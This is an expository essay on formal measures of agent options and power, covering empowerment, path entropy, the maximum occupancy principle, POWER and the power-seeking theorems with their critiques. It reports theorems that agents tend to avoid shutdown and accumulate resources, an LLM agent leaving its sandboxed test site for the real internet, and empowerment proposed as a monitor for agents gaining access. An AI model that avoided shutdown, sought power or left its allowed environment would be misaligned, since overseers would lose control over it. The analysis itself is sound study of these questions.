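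Salge and colleagues describe several shortcuts. "Impoverished" empowerment keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most, extends each by another *n* steps, and repeats. For continuous movements, Tobias Jung and colleagues sampled the outcomes of a representative set of actions, but this was too slow for a robot to do as it moved. A faster method assumes that an action's effects are proportional to its size, with some random noise added. Engineers already have efficient ways to find the capacity of such a channel. But the assumption smooths out sudden gains in control, such as when an agent comes within reach of a box.

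Applying this faster method to a pendulum showed that an agent's strength can also change which states it prefers. An agent with a weak motor swung the pendulum up and balanced it at the top, where a small push has a large effect. An agent with a strong enough motor could leave the pendulum hanging, because it could reach all the relevant positions from there.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to estimate a state's empowerment from the number of different skills an agent can carry out from it. A *skill* is a labelled policy. During training, a network predicts the label from the state in which the skill began and a later state it led to, and the agent gets more reward the more accurate the prediction is. A second policy then learns to seek out states from which the agent can carry out many distinguishable skills. The estimate is in principle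 a lower bound, because the agent may not have learned the best skills. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a small example in which three actions lead to three different states. If all the skills choose actions at random, the resulting state gives no information about the skill's label, but if each of three skills takes a different action, it gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

The researchers tested the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. After a billion steps of training with no reward from the game, the agent regularly unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements in a single run. The best earlier result for an agent trained only to explore was about 5.5. The agent gathered wood, made tools, and avoided or killed zombies. Early in training, it also walled itself in with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Another agent,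 trained only to stay alive, learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

This is good evidence that empowerment can produce useful behaviour in a fairly rich world. But the researchers had first chosen which variables to count, because an agent can otherwise score highly by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. In Crafter they counted only the agent's control over its inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent rewarded for controlling those might practise lowering its own health. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When the measure covered all 42 variables, the robot walked to the middle of the arena and ignored the ball. It went to the ball when the researchers counted only the ball's position.

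### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model acts by producing text, for instance to click a link or to use an airline's booking system. The same situation can be described to it in many ways, and a method that counts states would treat each wording as a new state. To avoid this, Song and colleagues convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then train two networks to recognise which later observation followed from a given moment. One network gets only the current observation, while the other also gets the agent's action. They measure the agent's influence by how much the action helps the second network.

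This gives *effective* empowerment, the information that the agent's actual choices carry into the future. Unlike the 2005 definition, it does not take the maximum over everything the agent could do, so the diner who orders soup every evening again scores zero.

In small text games, where the researchers could also calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations in a grid game, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for simple counting. An agent's score also fell when it no longer reasoned step by step before acting, from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

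The researchers proposed effective empowerment as a test of general ability that needs no list of tasks, but the evidence is mixed. They ran four models, all now old, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. In three of the four domains, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all models and sites, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as how many different pages an agent visited, had even lower correlations with reward.

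The reward in these comparisons also shrinks with every extra step. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 17% of the time and its GPT-4o 14%, but o3's empowerment score was 0.39 bits and GPT-4o's was 0.71. The researchers point out that o3 took more steps to succeed. The empowerment score would mislead someone who cared mainly about whether the agent finished these tasks.

Some agents scored well by doing useless things. Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation Reddit site in 40% of its attempts and went to the real internet, where it found varied content but no answers. In a customer-service test with retail tasks, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smallest models had the highest scores. They invented many invalid commands, and each kind of mistake produced its own error message. Like the agent with eight tiles, these agents could observe the effects of their actions, but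 those effects didn't matter.

Song and colleagues also suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains access to something important. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do anything else. GPT-4o, which could remember one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a correct password scored 0.21 bits on average, and typing a wrong one scored −0.15. The gap was clear, although the negative figure reflects error in the estimate, since true mutual information can never be negative.

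A monitor that could pick out such moments without a list of what to look for would help anyone supervising an agent. However, effective empowerment registers access only when the agent's actions make a difference. An agent that obtained a password and didn't use it for a month would score zero for that month, even though it could have taken over the shop on any day.

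## Can options be measured as the variety of possible futures?

Empowerment counts only the futures that an agent can choose between. A simpler idea is to count every future that could follow from the present, whether or not the agent can choose between them. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) turns this idea into an imaginary physical force and suggests that it might explain intelligent behaviour.

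### A push towards open futures

The force depends on *path entropy*, the Shannon entropy of the possible future courses of events. If a system is now in state *X*, and *x*(*t*) is one course it could take up to a horizon τ, its path entropy is

*S*(*X*, τ) = −*k* ∫ Pr(*x*(*t*) | *X*) ln Pr(*x*(*t*) | *X*) D*x*(*t*).

This is the formula for the entropy of a coin toss, with whole histories in place of heads and tails. The integral adds up all the histories, and Boltzmann's constant, *k*, puts the result in physicists' units. Suppose a walker flips a fair coin before each step to choose left or right. In open country, two steps give her four equally likely paths, or 2 bits of entropy. If she starts one step from a cliff, the entropy is only 1.5 bits, because half the time she falls on the first step and never flips again.

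The force pushes the system in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest:

*F* = *T* ∇*S*,

where *T* sets the strength of the push. It would move the walker away from the cliff. Unlike a system that produces entropy as fast as it can at every moment, a system under this force can pass through a dull present to reach a more varied future. The force vanishes if the horizon is zero, if every position is like every other, or if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random. In a world without chance, each state has exactly one future, so path entropy is zero everywhere. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore added a heat bath to their simulations, which gave the moving parts random kicks at regular intervals.

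### Four simulations

| Simulation | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Particle in a box | The force acts on the particle | The particle moves to the centre |
| Cart and pole | The force acts only on the cart, and the pole starts out hanging down | The cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright |
| Tool use | The force acts on a large disc. One small disc lies free, and another sits in a tube too narrow for the large disc | The large disc knocks the free disc into the tube, which releases the other |
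| Cooperation | Separate forces act on two discs in separate compartments. A string joins a handle in each compartment and runs over a bar that holds an object out of reach | The discs line up, push both handles down together and bring the object within reach |

The tool and cooperation puzzles imitate tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees, crows, rooks and elephants. The discs solve them because path entropy counts the movements of every part of the system, including parts that the force doesn't act on. An object stuck in a tube adds nothing to the variety of futures until it is freed and can move around. The same measure would favor letting a wasp out of a jar, because it counts possible movements whether or not they are harmful.

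Wissner-Gross and Freer made success easier by choosing the masses and the drag so that two discs pulling the string together worked far better than one pulling alone. They also made the task harder by starting the discs out of line, so that badly timed pulling would take the string away from one of them. The force had to be strong enough to overcome the system's own forces, and the horizon had to be long enough, which for the pole meant longer than it takes to swing through half a circle. Most importantly, the discs didn't have to learn the laws that governed the tube and the string, as a crow does, because the calculation of the force already included them.

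### The claim to explain intelligence

The objective of Wissner-Gross's software is path entropy, which its designers chose. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), however, he says that the software "self-determines what its own objective is" and calls the idea behind it a "grand unified theory of intelligence".

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up, since real particles don't behave this way. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replied that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented law. But he agreed with the critics about a video for Wissner-Gross's start-up, which advertised software that could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". Ball wondered whether the software had made any money or had only done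 well in a simple simulated market. In an earlier post, he pointed out that the researchers had simply imposed the force on their particles. He also reported their suggestion that natural selection might favour things that behave as if the force acted on them. In that case, the force would describe behaviour produced by evolution and would need no new physics.

Kappen (2013) raises a more damaging objection in *Comment*, arguing that the formula should produce no force at all in the simplest examples. If each moment depends only on the one before, path entropy is the sum of the entropy that the random kicks add at each step. In the simulations the kicks were equally strong everywhere, so the sum is the same from every starting point. Walls that bounce a particle back don't change this. The walker loses entropy near a cliff because a fall ends her coin flips, but near a wall that bounced her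 back she would still have 2 bits, as long as the two flips took her to different places. Kappen allows that absorbing walls would create a force, and that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. He doesn't think either explains the particle in the box or the pole. If he is right, the formula does not explain the simulation results, even if the simulations ran as Wissner-Gross and Freer describe.

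Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, adds that a simpler model had produced the main equations a decade earlier. Researchers still use the measure. For example, *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes populations of agents that each follow path entropy and together form spatial patterns.

Even without these technical problems, the resemblance to intelligence has another explanation, which is that open options help with almost any goal. Seeking them is therefore poor evidence that they are the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats keeping options open as a means to maximising a utility function, and mentions a program that learned to play Othello by seeking many moves for itself and few for its opponent. Unlike the Othello program, an agent that valued path entropy for its own sake would have some reason to leave its opponent free to move, because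 path entropy counts everyone's movements.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Wissner-Gross and Freer's particles make no choices. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, keep the aim of varied futures but give it to an agent that acts. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, the agent tries to fill as much as it can of the space of future actions and states. Food and other rewards matter only because they let it keep moving. It chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

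Σ γᵗ [α *H*(*A* | *s*ₜ) + β *H*(*S*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], summed over all future steps *t*.

Here *H*(*A* | *s*ₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and *H*(*S*′ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the entropy of the next state after it acts. The weight α sets how much varied behaviour is rewarded, β sets how much unpredictable results are rewarded, and γ is the discount factor. A dead agent can only stay in the same state, so being dead has a score of zero.

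In the world with two doors, let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be very close to 1. The occupancy agent then goes to the hall about four times in five and to the closed room about one time in five, which makes all five end states equally likely. An agent that maximised one-step empowerment would always choose the hall. The occupancy agent sometimes chooses the closed room, even though this gives up its options, because always choosing the hall would make its behaviour less varied.

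The risk that the agent makes a fatal move shrinks very fast as it has more to lose. If it had nine free moves at every later step and γ were 0.99, it would make a fatal move less than once in 10⁹⁴ times.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of occupancy. They require that the gain from a step depend only on its probability, that less probable steps bring larger gains, and that the gain change smoothly with probability. The expected gain from two steps must also equal the sum of the expected gains from each. They prove that only −*k* log *p*, where *p* is the step's probability and *k* is positive, meets these conditions.

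The condition that gains add up over steps is the hardest to meet. Two certain steps in a row make one certain path, so the gain from a certain step must equal twice itself and is therefore zero. If a step with probability ½ precedes one with probability ¼, the path has probability ⅛, and logarithms give 1 + 2 = 3 bits for the steps and 3 bits for the path. A simpler measure such as 1 − *p* would give ½ + ¾ = 1¼ for the steps but ⅞ for the path.

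The proof shows how to measure success at occupying path space, but it gives no reason to want to do so. It also supports only equal weights for an action and its result, because it treats the two as a single step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then allow any positive α and any non-negative β, and in most of their experiments they set β to zero, so only the agent's own actions count.

### A mouse, a pole and a pet

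In one experiment, the occupancy agent lived in four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in a corner of every room. It could store 100 units of energy, used one per step and gained 10 from each visit to the food. For comparison, the researchers built an agent that earned reward for staying alive, plus a tiny bonus for food. They made it act at random 45% of the time, which let its behaviour vary while it lived as long as the occupancy agent. Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent travelled through all four rooms, while the reward agent mostly stayed near one food source. A third agent that only moved at random soon starved. When the occupancy agent ran low on energy, it went almost directly to food.

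In another experiment, the occupancy agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. It learned to lure the cat around an obstacle, clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for survival also lured the cat, but went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. In a third test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and died if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track. The survival agent held the pole nearly still, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

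Agents rewarded for variety behaved in varied ways, as expected, but they also ate, fled and balanced without any reward for doing so. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that this survival instinct is implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states. The model's design leaves an agent with no energy only one possible action. With a different choice of states, death could count as having many possible futures, because a dead mouse's molecules can still move in an enormous number of ways.

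Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also gave the agent a pet that wandered at random, and a lever that opened or closed a fence across the pet's path. With β at zero, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since it used the lever only for variety. With β equal to α, it left the fence open almost all the time. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but it is a strange one, because the agent values the pet only as a source of unpredictable movement. If the pet always walked straight to its basket, the agent would have no reason to open the fence, however much the pet wanted to get there.

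### When the floor chooses

Suppose the floor of the hall throws the agent through one of the four doors at random. The agent can still try to walk towards any door, but this has as little effect as ordering from the kitchen that sent out dishes at random. With α at 1, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure, in bits | The agent chooses the door | The floor chooses the door |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the endings | 2 | 2 |
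| Empowerment | 2 | 0 |
| Occupancy, β = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Occupancy, β = 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Occupancy, β = −1 | 2 | 0 |

With β at 1, the random floor scores twice as much as a free choice, because the agent gets 2 bits for trying doors at random and another 2 for where the floor throws it. Even with β at zero, the agent gets the full score for actions that do nothing. A negative β subtracts the unpredictability of the results from the score. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention a negative β as an approximation to empowerment but don't study it.

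An agent rewarded for varied futures may therefore seek out noise. By Kappen's formula, doubling the typical size of the random kicks along one direction adds one bit of path entropy per step, so if some places were noisier than others, the force would tend to push towards them.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, whether an agent is drawn to noise depends on its settings. In one version of the four rooms, every action in one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher β spent more time there. Agents with a higher γ, which are more patient, spent less, because they couldn't count on reaching food from a room where their actions had no effect. But patience keeps an agent away from noise only when the noise is dangerous. If food were reliably supplied in the noisy room, a patient agent with a positive β would have no reason to leave.

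Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present this attraction to noise as a way to model agents that like or dislike risk, and cite evidence that people sometimes prefer noise too. That is a fair defence of a theory of behaviour, but a designer who wanted a powerful agent would still have built one that can prefer random outcomes to outcomes it controls.

Empowerment avoids this problem, but it can lead an agent to seek control that teaches it nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, an agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so permanently turns off a display. If the agent keeps the display on, it gets a digit that it can control and a colour that changes at random. An agent rewarded for surprise keeps the display on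 because the output is hard to predict. An agent rewarded for empowerment also keeps it on, because it can control the digit but not the alarm.

In a separate test with equal weights, Viteri and colleagues found that a maximum occupancy agent took the informative action only one time in three. The principle gives an action that leads at random to either of two places twice the weight of an action with a certain result and an equally varied future, whether or not the agent learns anything from the random one. Knowledge is one of the resources that give an agent power, but these results weaken the case that valuing variety or control will make an agent curious.

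### Active inference

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it expects. A warm-blooded animal, for example, "expects" a body temperature of about 37°C, and it shivers or finds shade to make that true. The agent also seeks information about parts of the world that it can't observe directly. It chooses actions with a low *expected free energy*:

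*G* = −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − expected information gain.

*P*(*o*) is high for outcomes *o* that the agent expects or prefers, so the first term is small when the outcomes it prefers are likely. The information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs.

The agent has no reason to watch static on a screen, because it learns nothing about the world from it. But if it has no preference among the four endings, the formula implies that it should prefer the random floor to choosing a door. Choosing a door gives it no new information, whereas being thrown through one at random and seeing where it lands counts as 2 bits. A strong enough preference for one ending reverses the choice, so the preferences someone gave the agent are what keep it from seeking this kind of noise.

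*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares the theories on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source can run out, and the agent can tell whether one has food only by standing on it. The researchers gave the active inference agent a low preference for running out of energy and equal preferences for all other states. It spent most of its time around one source, where it could eat and keep track of whether food remained. The agent that maximised empowerment behaved similarly. The occupancy agent, with β at zero, travelled back and forth between the sources, depending on how much energy it had and where it believed there was food.

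The active inference agent is cautious because of its preferences. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic and fully known world, such an agent planning over a long, discounted future acts just like one that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. If a single safe routine kept it alive, it would repeat that routine for ever, and its preferences would give it no reason to use its other options.

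## Can power be measured by the goals it would serve?

Empowerment gives weight to floor tiles, and path entropy gives weight to random kicks, because neither measure accounts for what anyone might want. Economists who study freedom of choice had a similar problem when comparing menus of options. One of their solutions is to score each menu by how well it would serve the goals a chooser might turn out to have. The POWER measure applies the same idea to artificial agents. It can exclude worthless options, but only after someone has decided which goals to include.

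### Three axioms that lead to counting

To rank menus by the freedom they offer, Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single dish offer equal freedom, because neither leaves the diner a choice.
- A menu with two dishes offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Adding the same new dish to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

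The only ranking that satisfies all three orders menus by their number of dishes. Soup alone ranks equal to fish alone, so the two menus stay equal when rice is added to both. Swapping one dish at a time makes all menus of the same length equal. Soup and fish together rank above soup alone, and this still holds when rice is added to both, so three dishes rank above two. Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule "naive", so their theorem is as much a puzzle as an argument for using the rule.

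The problem lies in the axiom about adding a dish. If one menu offers only soup and another only fish, and the same soup under a French name is added to both, the axiom makes the new menus equal, although one offers soup or fish and the other offers only soup, under two names. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a count that treats similar options as one. Van Hees, in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, objects that this ignores degrees of difference. Once two options count as dissimilar, the count is the same whether they are soup and fish or soup and a sailing boat.

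Other economists consider who would want the extra dish. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, describes several rules based on a reference set of preferences, usually those a reasonable person might have in the chooser's situation. One rule counts only the dishes that are the best on the menu according to at least one of these preferences. It leaves out spoiled soup, but it still counts a good soup twice if the menu lists it under two names, because the two entries tie for first place.

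The economist James Foster's rule avoids this. It ranks menu A at least as high as menu B if, for every preference in the reference set, A's best dish is at least as good as B's. Listing the same soup again under a second name therefore doesn't raise a menu's rank. However, the rule can't rank soup alone against fish alone if some reasonable people prefer soup and others prefer fish.

### Kreps and next week's dinner

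Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who chooses a menu now and a dish from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant for next week. If she knows exactly what she will want, a menu is worth only as much as its best dish, so combining two menus never makes one that is better than both. Kreps wanted to allow for people who strictly prefer the combined menu.

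He assumed a finite set of dishes and a consistent ranking of all the menus made from them, with two further conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding the dishes in B doesn't improve menu A, then adding them doesn't improve any larger menu that contains A.

A stamp collector who cares only about complete sets would violate the condition about larger menus. Adding stamp 2 to stamp 1 has no value to him, but adding it to stamps 1 and 3 completes the set.

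Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. There is some list of possible tastes *s*, and a number *u*(*a*, *s*) for how much each taste values dish *a*, such that the value of a menu *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σ max *u*(*a*, *s*).

The maximum picks the best dish in *A* for each taste, and the sum runs over all the tastes. Their probabilities are already inside *u*. For example, suppose the diner thinks she is equally likely to be hungry or unwell next week:

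| Menu | Value if hungry | Value if unwell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Soup | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Steak and soup | 10 | 6 | 8 |

She values the longer menu because it lets her choose after she knows how she feels. If a doctor could tell her today that she will be unwell, she would give up the option of steak without asking for anything in return. On this reading, options are valuable only for the later choice they allow.

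But the theorem can't show why someone chooses as they do. An agent that ranks menus by the number of dishes also meets Kreps's conditions. Its choices fit a list of possible tastes, one per dish, where each taste assigns 1 to its own dish and 0 to every other. So an agent that values options for their own sake chooses the same menus as a diner who thinks she is equally likely to crave any one of forty dishes. Their choices differ only once the diner learns more about what she will crave. If she learns it will be soup, she will no longer give up anything to keep the other 39 dishes on the menu, but the agent that counts dishes still will.

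Choices between menus also give limited information about these tastes. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard formulas can't separate tastes from their probabilities. If the diner had only a one in four chance of being hungry, but steak was worth 20 and soup 8 when she was hungry, and soup was worth 4 when she was unwell, all three averages in the table would stay the same. Sadowski separates the two by letting her choice of menu depend on something observable, such as the weather. Kreps's original model also could not pin down the list of tastes itself. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, do this by giving people a richer set of menus to choose from. A designer who hoped to learn which goals matter by watching people keep their options open would need similar extra information.

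### Free insurance and the value of choosing

Kreps left open whether choice could also be valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it is not. In his main example, rational people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without it, but they all prefer free insurance to either. If freedom of choice had value in itself, he argues, the following claims should all hold:

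1. Being able to buy or skip insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy it.
2. Adding free insurance as a further option can't make that freedom worse.
3. Having all three options is no better, as freedom of choice, than having only free insurance, because nobody rational would pick either of the others.
4. So having only free insurance offers better freedom of choice than being forced to buy insurance.

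But neither situation in step 4 offers any choice, so neither can offer better freedom of choice than the other. Gustafsson concludes that choice is worth having only for what it leads to.

Someone who counts options can reject step 3, since three options are more than one. The philosopher Thomas Hurka also rejects it, and thinks that clearly worse options still add to the value of a choice. An example from Amartya Sen makes this view hard to accept. A buyer who can already have a good car is also offered a similar car with a defective gearbox. Someone could still build an agent that counts options despite the paradox, but the agent would give up something useful to keep the defective car available.

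Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who had proved a similar theorem, thought the paradox arises because people conflate the ability to satisfy many reasonable preferences with the need to make significant choices. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when someone combines the two into one overall value. But an engineer doesn't have to combine them, and the measure that AI researchers have developed furthest uses only the ability to satisfy many preferences.

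### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal here is a reward function *R*, which assigns a reward to each state. Someone first chooses a distribution *D*, which fixes how likely each reward function is. For each one, *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent could earn starting from state *s*. Then

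POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where E takes the average over reward functions in proportion to their probabilities. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't change. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step. If the agent could get a reward of 1 at every future step, its discounted total would be γ/(1 − γ), and the factor brings this back to 1.

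In the world with two doors, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the closed room, the agent gets that room's reward forever, which averages 0.5. From the hall, it can go to the best of four end states. The chance that all four rewards are below *x* is *x*⁴, so the best one averages 4/5, and the hall's POWER is 0.8. An agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up will go to the hall with probability 4/5, because each of the five end states is equally likely to be the best and four of them are reached through the hall. A less patient agent also cares about the step it spends in the hall, and its probability of going there is 0.5 + 0.3γ.

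The same calculation works for the cases that caused trouble for the other measures:

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Closed room | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Hall, where the agent chooses a door | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Hall, where the floor chooses at random | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Closed room with eight tiles, each with its own random reward | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Closed room with eight tiles that all have the same reward | 3 bits | 0.5 |

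The random floor doesn't increase POWER, because the agent can't steer towards the best end state. The tiles don't increase it either if no goal distinguishes between them. If the goals do distinguish between them, the closed room scores higher than the hall, as it did under empowerment when the agent got a better camera. The ranking now depends on the choice of goals instead of the choice of sensors.

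Turner and colleagues give a further reason to prefer POWER to empowerment. Suppose a traveller picks one town for lunch and another for the night. In one country, each lunch town has a road to only one night town, while in another, each has roads to all of them. If both countries have the same number of towns, the traveller has the same empowerment over one step and over two, because empowerment depends only on where the trip can end. But a traveller who wants a particular lunch town and a particular night town can be sure of reaching both only in the better-connected country, and POWER reflects this difference.

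The formula for POWER has the same form as Kreps's. It takes the best result for each possible goal and averages over the goals. An agent that maximised POWER would therefore act as if it were about to learn what it wanted, even if it never did.

POWER also avoids Gustafsson's contradiction, but it partly measures how good the available outcomes are, not just how much control the agent has. If every goal in *D* gives a comfortable cell a higher reward than a bare one, the comfortable cell has more POWER, even though a prisoner can't change anything in either. POWER separates control from the quality of the outcomes only if the goals in *D* don't favour some outcomes from the start.

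It also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy. By that standard, anyone who buys a ticket for next week's lottery has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues agree that this seems wrong, and suggest using the best policy the agent knows how to find instead. In their example, an agent that doesn't yet understand its world can do no better than the average of the end states. It can reach the best of three once it has explored, and the best of five once it understands everything. With uniform rewards, its POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to about 0.83, although the world hasn't changed.

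### When the closed room wins

The hall had more POWER because the goals treated all five end states alike. Suppose instead that some goals assign a value of 1 to the closed room and 0 to everything else. The remaining goals are uniform, as before, and the agent is patient.

| Share of goals that want only the closed room | POWER of the closed room | POWER of the hall | Share of all goals that favour the hall |
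|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.08 | 8% |

If 90% of goals are best met in a room the agent can never leave, the agent gains POWER by entering it. Turner and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution", and they note that if every goal is best met by switching the agent off, the switched-off state has the most POWER.

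The closed room's average score across all goals overtakes the hall's once the closed room is better for about 23% of goals. At 30%, those goals score nothing in the hall, while the others lose fairly little in the closed room. The closed room therefore has the higher average even though the hall is better for most goals.

The state with more POWER can also be the worse choice for most goals when goals are uniformly distributed. Turner and colleagues describe a fork between a state that can reach three end states, which has a POWER of 3/4, and a state that can reach only two, which has a POWER of 2/3. Going to the state with less POWER is best for two thirds of the goals, because the other state would be a detour for them. So it is not true by definition that most agents seek POWER.

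### What the theorem proves

Although the ranking can reverse this easily, Turner and colleagues prove general results about power by considering every distribution together with its rearrangements. A rearrangement keeps the same rewards but changes which states get them.

For a patient agent at the two doors, any goal that makes the closed room the best choice can be turned into one that makes the hall the best choice by swapping the rewards of the closed room and one of the end states beyond the hall. Every goal that makes the closed room the best choice therefore has a partner that makes the hall the best choice, while some goals that make the hall the best choice have no partner. The same reasoning applies to the 90% example. If the popular end state could be any of the five, the hall would have more POWER in four cases out of five.

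The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Suppose one choice leads to a set of possible long-run outcomes, and relabelling the states turns the outcomes of another choice into part of this set. If the two sets don't overlap with the agent's other long-run outcomes, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues also prove similar results for impatient agents, but those require a stricter match between the paths themselves. The two doors don't meet that condition, because an agent that chooses the hall has to spend a step there first.

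Designers of simulated worlds usually represent shutdown as a single end state, so the theorem applies to it. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads only to "game over", while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible. For any reward function, even one unrelated to the game's normal score, most rearrangements therefore favour staying alive.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that sees which state it is in and acts perfectly. It also counts every rearrangement equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others in practice. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

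### Thorstad's objections

Much of Thorstad's (2024) criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* rests on the fact that designers don't assign rewards at random. He asks what it means to find that "most" goals favour an action. The finding makes no difference to the agent itself, which acts on the goal it has, whatever it would do with a rearranged one. It matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with a rearranged goal, which depends on how well designers can shape goals. For example, someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values would favour one of the last three, but nobody expects a fairly decent person to be tempted by them for that reason.

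Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may well be right, but the theorem shows only that a designer who made no effort to specify a good reward would probably get an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also doubts that keeping options open amounts to taking power from people. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that few assumptions about an agent's goals support only the conclusion that it will tend to preserve its options, keep its current goals and leave less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

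Another of Thorstad's objections applies directly to POWER as a measure. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state could be something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. The theorem's defenders then have two choices. They can say that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then their argument depends on what agents value rather than on the number of states. Or they can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless.

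Dreamland is a bigger version of the closed room with eight tiles. As an objection to predictions about AI, it shows that those predictions depend on how finely someone divides up the states. If an agent had POWER as its final goal, the goal itself would depend on that division. If its reward distribution gave every number of sheep its own independent reward, the agent would have a good reason to go to Dreamland and stay there.

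### Which rankings need no distribution?

Tarsney tries to say as much as possible about power without choosing a particular distribution over goals. He assumes only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, that it rules out no pattern of utilities, and that agents are not indifferent to everything. He then looks for ways to rank situations by power that predict what an agent with random goals is likely to choose.

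The simplest way to compare the power two situations give an agent is by inclusion. One situation gives more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could in the other, and more. In the two doors example, the start gives more power than the hall, because a patient agent at the start can still get everything the hall offers and can also choose the closed room. Being in the hall is therefore worse for some goals and better for none. Tarsney thinks that survival roughly fits this pattern, since an agent that survives could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore it.

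A stronger result holds when one situation gives the agent a better chance than another of getting anything it might want. Almost every goal then favours the more powerful situation. Extra money or computing capacity might come close to meeting this condition. But Tarsney admits that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy either condition, since nearly every action rules something out.

The hall and the closed room show the problem, because neither one's outcomes include the other's. To compare them, Tarsney has to ignore which outcomes are available and look only at the shape of each set. Relabelling one of the hall's end states as the closed room puts the closed room's single outcome among the hall's. He proves that an agent with random goals is then at least as likely to choose the hall as the closed room. The proof doesn't depend on a particular distribution of goals, but it assumes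 that the agent is no more likely to want the closed room than any other end state.

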